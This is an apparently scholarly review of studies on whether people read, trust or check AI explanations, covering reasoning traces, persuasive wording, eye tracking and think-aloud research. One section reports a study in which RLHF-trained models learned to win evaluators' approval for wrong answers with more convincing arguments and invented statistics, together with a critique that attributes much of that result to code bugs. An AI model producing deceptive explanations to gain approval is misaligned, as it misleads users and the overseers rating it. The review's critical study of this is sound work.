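At the end, participants rated their trust in the system. The average correlation between trust and the size of belief change, regardless of direction, was about 0.30 in the group that saw only verdicts and 0.18 in the group with plausible explanations. Sergeeva and colleagues suggest that people rely on the system's reputation when they have no good argument to judge, and otherwise judge the argument. Tešić and Hahn found that explanations between people worked largely by making the speaker seem reliable. The effect of a plausible machine explanation may depend less on perceived reliability, so a warning that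 the system is unreliable might not undo it.

Participants in the health study weren't paid more for being right, and people checking advice about their own illness might take more care. The study also had no group that gave a second rating without feedback, so it can't show how much of the change in ratings came from reconsidering the statement.

### Reasoning traces and two-sided explanations

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared the kinds of explanation that people now see from language models. It used hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an argument about such a problem but usually couldn't solve it. Each person judged whether the model's answers to eight problems were right. Four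 were wrong, and participants earned a bonus of 25 cents for every correct judgement.

The researchers randomly placed people in one of five groups, with 25 in each:

- The first group saw only the answer.
- The second also saw the full reasoning trace of DeepSeek R1, the model that had answered the problems.
- The third saw a summary of that trace, much as users of current products do.
- The fourth saw a one-sided explanation, which another model wrote afterwards to defend the answer.
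- The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, also written afterwards, with arguments for and against the answer.

The paper's tables support a different conclusion from its abstract. According to the abstract, traces and one-sided explanations made people accept more answers, right or wrong, and only two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Its main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw no explanation. The measure depends on how many right answers people accept as well as on how many wrong ones, so it can't show by itself whether an explanation led people into error. Because half of the answers were wrong, wrong acceptance can be worked out from two other figures in the paper, right acceptance and precision (the share of accepted answers that were right):

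wrong acceptance = right acceptance × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

With no explanation, this gives 60.9% × 0.467 ÷ 0.533, or 53.4%. With full traces, it gives 76.0% × 0.421 ÷ 0.579, or 55.3%. Traces therefore raised right acceptance by about 15 points and wrong acceptance by about 2. The paper also reports both rates directly, with slightly different values:

| What people saw | Right acceptance | Wrong acceptance | "False trust" |
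|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Only one-sided explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers, and they increased acceptance of right answers much more. With full traces, the gap between the two acceptance rates was 21 points, the same as with two-sided explanations, compared with 6 points with no explanation. Palod and colleagues state that only two-sided explanations both raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones relative to the answer alone, but summaries did so too.

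The sample is too small to rank the five kinds. Each group judged at most 100 wrong answers, so the 7-point advantage of two-sided explanations over no explanation comes from about seven answers. Even the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided explanations could be due to chance. The rise in acceptance of correct answers with full traces is borderline significant if every judgement is treated as independent, and less certain than that because each person judged four correct answers. The main text reports no significance tests.

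Results for smaller groups are even less certain. People who thought they might solve a problem with more time did best with two-sided explanations (64.0% of judgements correct, against 47.4% with the answer alone). Those who said they couldn't solve it did slightly better with full traces (58.9%) than with two-sided explanations (56.7%).

### When an explanation seems helpful

After each problem, people also rated whether the explanation had helped them understand how the system reached its answer. The one-sided explanations did best, with 83% of ratings favourable, compared with 56.5% for full traces. But a different model had written the one-sided explanations after the system had answered, so they couldn't describe how it reached the answer except by luck.

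The paper's percentages contain enough information to work out how often people found each kind of explanation helpful when the answer was right and when it was wrong:

| Explanation | Helpful when the answer was right | Helpful when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning trace | 62% | 51% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 62% |
| One-sided explanation | 84% | 82% |
| Two-sided explanation | 76% | 69% |

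For one-sided explanations the two columns hardly differ, so whether an explanation seemed helpful was almost no clue to whether the answer was right. For traces they differ a little. A reader who started out 50% confident that the answer was right should have moved to about 55% if the trace seemed helpful and to about 44% if it didn't.

People reacted far more strongly than that. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't, treating a weak clue as nearly decisive. Their judgment of the answer may partly have caused the rating, because they rated the trace after judging the answer and may have marked it down if they had already rejected the answer.

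Two-sided explanations are attractive because the reader doesn't have to think of the case against the answer. Hirt and Markman's experiments suggest that an opposing case helps only if it is believable. A model told to argue against its own correct answer may produce a weak objection, which would do no harm, or a strong one, which could persuade the reader to reject the answer. In this experiment, people didn't reject more right answers with two-sided explanations than with no explanation. It would take much larger groups to find out whether the explanations also help people reject wrong answers.

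### Similar examples

Explanations without words can also take different forms. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, 274 people named the species of birds in 12 photographs, saw a system's answer and could then change their own. The system was right about seven of the 12. One group saw highlights on the parts of the photograph that had influenced the system's answer. Another saw the two training photographs that the system treated as most similar, and a third saw those similar photographs with highlights on them.

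| Explanation | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Highlights | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Similar photographs | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Similar photographs with highlights | 50.4% | 72.7% |

Explanations that included similar photographs made people more willing to change their minds, whether the system was right or wrong. Final accuracy hardly differed between the groups, ranging from 63.4% to 66.9%.

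In the second part, the same people guessed the system's answer from the explanation alone. When the answer was wrong and the explanation matched it well, those who saw similar photographs guessed it about 34 percentage points more often than those who saw only highlights. People could see what the system had mistaken the bird for, but this did not protect them from making the same mistake. When two photographs of the wrong species closely resemble the bird, they show why the system went wrong but also make its answer look reasonable.

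A loan officer might have the same difficulty with past cases. If the system shows two similar past applicants who defaulted, the officer learns what the system is reacting to, but not how many similar applicants repaid.

### Persuasive wording

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters how persuasively a language model explains its advice. GPT-4o predicted whether people earned more than a certain income, or whether students would pass a course, and explained its predictions in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The extremely persuasive explanations included exaggerated and manipulative language. The model was right about 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the style.

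Each of 320 people made 20 judgements with the prediction alone or with one of the three explanation styles. The explanation appeared word by word, like a chatbot's reply, so that people would be less likely to skip it. After each judgement, they learned whether they had been right.

Contrary to the researchers' predictions, more persuasive wording did not make people follow the system more or judge less accurately. People did follow it significantly more with neutral explanations than with none. With extreme persuasion, they seemed to follow it less again, perhaps because they found the text unconvincing. Accuracy was about the same in all four conditions.

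Accuracy stayed flat even though people followed a mostly accurate system more often, which should have improved their results. A later analysis found that people given predictions alone followed right ones noticeably more than wrong ones, but that much of the extra agreement with explanations was on wrong predictions, which may be why accuracy didn't improve. Marusich and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, so it needs a separate test, but Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern with beer reviews.

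People took much longer to decide after reading explanations in the extreme style, even though the timer started only once the whole text had appeared. They may have been trying to separate the facts from the exaggeration. Fewer people did better than the system with persuasive explanations (22.5% with the milder style and 23.8% with the extreme one) than with neutral explanations (31.2%) or none (30.0%), but these differences could be due to chance.

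Each explanation here was given once and concerned a stranger's income or grades. Longer exchanges about things people care about can have larger effects. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they had endorsed by about 20% on average, and that the reduction was still present two months later. In follow-up experiments, the effect largely disappeared when the model was instructed to argue without facts or evidence. This fits the finding that stronger wording adds little. It doesn't show that facts protect people from error, since a model can also argue for a false claim with facts that are invented or selected to mislead.

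### Sharing someone's reasons or their conclusion

Advice can also match or clash with a person's values. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with advice from three chatbots. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare for a work presentation.

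If the questionnaire shows that someone cares more about other people than about achievement, the researchers would infer that this person's values favour going to the party. One adviser recommended the party because going would show care for the friend. Another recommended it because going would show competence and improve the person's reputation. The last recommended staying at home because caring for a friend in the long run means not overextending oneself. Each adviser kept to its pattern through all eight dilemmas.

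| Adviser shared the person's... | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Reasons but not conclusion | 40% |
| Reasons and conclusion | 31% |
| Conclusion but not reasons | 29% |

Park and colleagues interpret this as a preference for alternative views that rest on one's own values. But if people wanted shared reasons, they should also have preferred the adviser that shared their reasons and their conclusion to the one that shared only their conclusion, and they chose these two about equally often.

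A simpler explanation is that people may have ignored the reasons and chosen an adviser that recommended what they already wanted to do. The researchers never asked people what they would do in each dilemma, but inferred it from the questionnaire. If that inference was correct 60% of the time, two advisers would share 60% of the choices and the third would get the remaining 40%, which is almost exactly the result. To rule this out, an experiment would have to record each person's own decision first.

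The preference also faded when people chose advisers for new tasks, such as replying to a hostile comment or screening job candidates, without seeing what the advisers would say. Compared with the first part, choices shifted by 12.9 points from the adviser that shared only their reasons towards the one that shared both, and no adviser was chosen reliably more often than the others. The share of people who declined all the advisers rose from 12% when the adviser would only be consulted to 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act on their behalf.

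These dilemmas have no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether shared reasons make people accept wrong advice. It does show that a company that records which reply a user prefers can't tell whether the user liked the conclusion, the argument or the combination of the two.

### Training on human approval

Companies use such preferences to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that score well. If people approve of a wrong answer because it comes with a convincing argument, training will reward the argument, and the model can learn to give deceptive explanations without anyone asking for them.

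*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version on ratings of similar arguments and another on general preferences from a website where users compare chatbots. In the second task, a model wrote programs. There were too few human ratings of programs to train on, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests, which resembled the simple checks their evaluators tended to run.

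People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each reading question, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

Training raised approval by 6 to 14 points but hardly made the outputs more correct. The table covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Since each reading question had two possible answers, the model gave the same wrong answer both times and only the argument changed.

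| Task | Training signal | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | General chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Before training, the model's arguments were often obviously flawed. In some, it began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing.

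Reduced effort does not seem to explain the evaluators' additional mistakes. On reading questions, they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a signal based on true correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled people much less often, which suggests that the flawed signal, rather than the training method, caused the problem.

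In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of what Wen and colleagues found. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and gave the model unusually easy ways to score well without doing the task. They corrected the problems in one of the three experiments, repeated it and found no evidence for the original claim.

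The other two experiments may or may not hold up under the same scrutiny, but the figures in the table are no longer good evidence of what ordinary training does. They also come from small models, with about 7 billion parameters, and from evaluators under time pressure. In the LessWrong version of their critique, Chandna and colleagues add that they don't dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. It remains unclear how strongly models respond to that incentive in practice.

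The answer matters for whether explanations can expose errors, because training a system on approval pushes it to give reasons that look good whether its advice is right or wrong. A bank could create the same pressure by retraining its system on the recommendations that loan officers accepted. Whenever an officer accepted a wrong recommendation to reject a loan, the retraining would reward the reasons given for it.

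## Eye tracking, thinking aloud and other records of how explanations are read

A loan officer who accepts a recommendation may have studied the reasons for it, glanced at them or never looked. The decision is the same in each case, but only an officer who read the reasons could have noticed a flaw in them. To find out what people do with explanations, researchers have timed their reading, tracked their eyes, counted their clicks and asked them to think aloud.

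### How long people read

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) began as a comparison of explanation formats and became a study of whether people read explanations at all. Each participant predicted whether 15 university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out, first alone and then with a suggestion from a system that was right about 11 of them. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw how much each fact about the student had affected it, shown as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text. The analysis covers 283 people.

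People took a median of 5.9 seconds to make a final decision, and less than five seconds in 44.8% of cases. The researchers had also hidden an instruction in one explanation, telling readers to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people who received it didn't comply. This doesn't prove that hardly anyone read the explanations, because the instruction came with the easiest case, in which the system agreed with everyone's first answer, and some people may have read it and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong.

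People took about half as long to make their final decision when the system agreed with them as when it disagreed. So if an officer and a system make the same mistake, the officer will probably give the explanation little attention, even though it might have exposed the error.

People were right in 75.1% of the final decisions they made in under two seconds, and in 66.8% of those that took more than 20 seconds. Spillner and colleagues infer that a glance often gave people enough information. But people also decide quickly when a case is easy or the system agrees with them, and they are more likely to be right in those cases anyway.

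When the system disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. They switched in 48% of cases when it was right and 34% when it was wrong (a RAIR of 0.48 and an RSR of 0.66). Text was especially persuasive for people with no experience of AI. After reading it, they switched to 76.7% of right suggestions and 73.3% of wrong ones, compared with 51.1% and 36.9% for people with experience.

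People also spent longest on the text, but a text takes longer to read than a highlight whether or not it convinces anyone. Once Spillner and colleagues took the format into account, the time people spent on the final decision had no significant effect on switching, so the longer times are not good evidence that careful reading changed people's minds. The study also tested the texts and bar charts in a second round, with a different prediction system from the round that tested highlights and no explanation, so some of the apparent effect of format may be an effect of the system.

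### Where people look

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (October 2026), Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues used eye-tracking glasses to record which part of the screen people were looking at. The participants were 12 ward managers or their assistants, and four nurses. A prototype system suggested six changes to a shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off instead of an early shift. In one version, each suggestion came with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing". All 16 people used both versions, in varying order, while thinking aloud.

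| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of gaze on the suggestions and any reasons (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of gaze on the shift plan (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Suggestions accepted, out of six (average) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in the decision, from 1 to 7 (average) | 5.69 | 5.75 |

Only the differences in gaze were statistically significant. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that people relied on the reasons instead of checking the plan. In their view, the reasons reassured people without being examined, much like the empty reason in the photocopier experiment.

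The results give this interpretation limited support. If the reasons had reassured people, they should have made them more confident or more willing to accept the suggestions, but they had no detectable effect on either, or on ratings of trust. The reasons also added text to one part of the screen, and if people spend a larger share of their viewing time there, a smaller share is left for the rest. People still looked at the plan for an average of 104 seconds with reasons, compared with 124 without. A planner who reads "reduction of overstaffing" knows what to look for and may need less time to check it.

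Researchers would have to include some bad suggestions to tell reassurance from efficient checking, and see whether people who look less at the plan miss more of them. This study counted how many suggestions people accepted but didn't measure whether they accepted the right ones. The eye tracker also treated the suggestions and their reasons as a single area, so it couldn't show which of the two people were reading. Three people missed the reasons entirely. The study had only 16 participants, so the reasons could have raised or lowered the number of suggestions accepted by half a suggestion without the study detecting it.

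Participants' comments about the explanations were more favourable than their behaviour. The researchers classified 32 comments as positive and only four as negative, and several participants said the reasons made them more willing to act on the advice. The interviewer had asked at least one of them a leading question, namely whether the explanations had improved trust.

### Thinking aloud

Comments are more informative when people make them while deciding. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud as they used a system's advice. Half judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Everyone judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with advice that was right for ten of them. They saw a LIME feature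 attribution for half of the cases and, for the other half, the two most similar people in the system's training data, with the system's prediction and the true answer for each.

In the recordings, people overruled the system for several reasons. Some had a strong view of the answer. One participant, who knew that truck drivers can earn a good deal, ignored a prediction that contradicted this. Others used their knowledge of particular facts to fault the explanation. One person noticed that the system had highlighted "university" in a biography but missed the word "adjunct", and concluded that the subject wasn't mainly a professor. People also looked for signs that a case was beyond the system's ability, such as mistakes about similar people or an attribution in which the reasons for and against nearly balanced.

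In formal models, people can catch errors only if they have intuitions about the task. They need these intuitions to form a view of the answer and to find fault with the system's reasons. But someone who knows little about incomes can still see that the system misjudged two similar people. The five participants who did worst alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5% when they saw examples.

Adding up the paper's counts for the two tasks gives these results:

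| Person's first answer and the system's advice | With feature attributions | With similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Person wrong, system right: person switched (RAIR) | 25 of 35 (71%) | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Person right, system wrong: person held firm (RSR) | 13 of 31 (42%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |
| Both wrong: person found the right answer | 3 of 47 (6%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

With examples, people were correct about 71% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the system and about 60% for people working alone. With feature attributions, they were only as accurate as the system. People seldom noticed errors they shared with the system, but they noticed them more often with examples.

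The examples worked well largely because they exposed the system's earlier mistakes. In 23 cases, the system had misjudged both of the similar people. Its new prediction was wrong every time, and participants gave the right answer in 20 of those cases. When it had judged both similar people correctly but was wrong about the new one, participants gave the right answer in only 9 of 33 cases. A feature attribution couldn't have revealed these mistakes because it doesn't contain the true answers. The similar photographs in the bird experiment illustrated the system's answer but didn't reveal its past mistakes either.

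Feature attributions seemed to weaken people's own judgement. One participant complained that the highlights made them "think less", and another described scanning the coloured words instead of reading the biography. In the income task, participants switched from a right answer to the system's wrong advice in eight cases after seeing an attribution. In five of these, the participant said they had little idea of the answer and deferred to the system. The biography task had ten such cases, and in four of them the participant criticized the explanation but still followed the advice.

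People who have to talk through their decisions probably pay more attention than usual, so inattention can't fully explain why attributions misled them. The study is small, though, and most participants had considerable experience with machine learning. Everyone judged the cases alone before seeing any advice, so some of the improvement over working alone may have come from seeing each case a second time. That doesn't affect the comparison between attributions and examples. Participants also couldn't tell which kind of explanation helped them more. Eleven preferred feature attributions, but seven of them had done better with examples.

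Long reasoning traces are harder to read in full, and people look for different things in them. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), some participants checked whether the model's opening plan made sense. Others went straight to key assumptions or watched for repetition as a sign of trouble. Many found the traces too long and badly organized to follow, and some checked individual steps with a web search instead. Participants in *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) all valued the chance to review a model's reasoning before its answer, but a long display kept them from engaging with it. Users may therefore welcome a reasoning trace but not read enough of it to find an error.

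### Reading the explanation or the evidence

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) recorded when people checked an explanation against the documents it referred to. This fact-checking experiment also appears in the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Its 208 participants assessed eight claims, one of which was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, they saw a language model's verdict and its level of certainty, and could open two source documents on the same screen. They then decided whether to use the verdict or ask for more research.

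One group saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. A third group saw only a sentence restating the verdict and its certainty.

| | No explanation | Explanation of verdict | Explanation of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Decisions in which people said they used the evidence | 67.8% | 71.0% | 64.8% |
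| Decisions in which people said they used the explanation | 34.4% | 61.4% | 59.5% |
| Right verdicts used | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

Explanations made people open fewer documents. Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, this is stronger evidence than the nurses' eye movements that explanations replace checking. Yet people didn't become detectably worse at rejecting wrong verdicts. Both kinds of explanation quoted or summarized the documents, so readers got some of the evidence without opening anything. That may be why the groups with explanations reported using the evidence about as often as the group without them. A system could also mislead such readers by quoting selectively, as Warren and colleagues warn.

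People reported using the evidence about equally often whether the verdict was right or wrong. Their comments suggest they turned to the documents when an explanation seemed flawed or incomplete. Only three people never opened a document, whereas most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a link. It probably helped that the documents were on the same screen and that the explanations pointed to particular passages.

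The task also affected what people read. In a trial run, three people thought aloud while judging whether claims were true, and they often concentrated on the documents and ignored the system. The researchers then asked whether people would use the system's verdict instead, and added a five-minute limit. Two further participants paid the system more attention. A loan officer whose job is to judge applicants may likewise read an explanation differently from one whose job is to check the system.

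Participants who used the evidence more tended to trust the system less (r = −0.29), perhaps because distrust prompted them to check. One wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". But another trusted the system less after finding that a verdict contradicted the evidence, so checking can also cause distrust. Participants rated their trust only at the end, and the correlation can't show which effect was stronger.

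The paper's correlations between trust and acceptance conflict. Across all participants, people with more trust used the verdicts more (r = 0.43), but the paper gives negative correlations within each of the three groups. Since the groups hardly differed in trust or acceptance, the two results can't both be right. The three negative figures average −0.29, so they are probably mislabelled correlations between trust and use of evidence.

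### How hard the decision feels

Ratings of mental effort are a less direct record of how people use advice. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people decide on eight loan applications and rate the difficulty of each decision from 1 to 7. One group had no help. The others saw the system's prediction, confidence and general accuracy, and some also saw similar past applications, SHAP bars, an if-then rule or counterfactuals.

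When the system's confidence was high, people had about 3.4 times the odds of following its advice and rated the decision 0.41 points easier, even though the advice was right less often. The researchers had chosen the applications so that two of the four high-confidence predictions were right, compared with three of the four low-confidence ones.

SHAP bars did not improve accuracy by the standard Cau and Spano had set in advance. People found counterfactuals harder to understand than the bars. According to the abstract, counterfactuals made people rely more on correct predictions. But on the usual reading of the paper's coefficients, they more than doubled the odds of a correct decision when the system was wrong and made almost no difference when it was right. That would be evidence that explanations can expose errors, but Cau and Spano ran this analysis after their planned tests, and it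 included only three wrong predictions.

Participants also ranked what had mattered to them, putting the applicant's details first, the explanation second, and the system's prediction, confidence and accuracy last. Yet the system's confidence strongly affected their decisions. They seem to have been partly aware of this, because they ranked the system's information above the explanation when the system's confidence was high.

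### From attention to belief

Records of attention are most conclusive when they show that someone didn't look. An officer who never looked at the reasons can't have learned anything from their content, though knowing that the system gave reasons might still have made it seem more competent. If the officer did look, the record doesn't show whether they understood the reasons, believed them or had already made up their mind.

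In another part of the nurse-scheduling study, the system drew a shaded band around its forecasts, and a wider band meant more uncertainty. When the researchers asked which day was most or least uncertain, people often chose a day where the band peaked or dipped, even with a note explaining how to read it. An eye tracker would have shown that they looked at the right part of the chart, but not that they misread it. The researchers found the mistake from people's answers and spoken reasoning.

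The same movement can also have several causes. In *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026), an AI assistant tracked readers' eyes and offered help where they seemed to struggle. Participants reported that it sometimes mistook rereading or skimming for confusion. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) found no correlation between how many times people clicked or hovered over explanations and how well they understood a tool for checking fairness. Curious people exploring the explanations and confused people searching them for help left similar logs.

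The reasons people give aloud show what they were considering, but not everything that influenced them. For example, some of Kuhl and Bush's participants adopted a hiring system's bias without noticing it. People may also give a sensible reason for a decision they made on other grounds. Chen, Liao and colleagues therefore use their recordings to suggest possible accounts, not to measure how much each kind of intuition mattered. To show that reading an explanation changed a belief, researchers would have to assign explanations at random, record what people read and measure the belief before and after.

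### Records from ordinary use

Evidence from systems in everyday use is scarce. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, Shia, Peng and colleagues (2026) followed 156 nurses at a hospital in Taiwan that introduced an AI scheduling system in July 2023. Nurses could see SHAP explanations of their shift assignments. Nearly 95% of the nurses had adopted the system by the third month, but 82 of them (52.6%) looked at the explanations at least once per scheduling cycle over the first six months.

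Nurses who used the explanations more were also more satisfied (r = 0.46). The explanations may have made them more satisfied, or nurses who already liked the system may have explored it more. Average satisfaction rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5 after the system arrived, but the hospital had also begun to share night and weekend shifts more evenly. The study had no comparison group that got the new schedules without explanations, so it can't separate these causes.

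These nurses were also reading about decisions that affected them, whereas a loan officer reads explanations before deciding about someone else. The study did not test whether reading the explanations changed what nurses believed or helped anyone catch a bad assignment. No published field records appear to link reading an explanation to detecting wrong advice. A bank could collect some of this evidence by logging which explanations its officers open and later checking which approved borrowers default.
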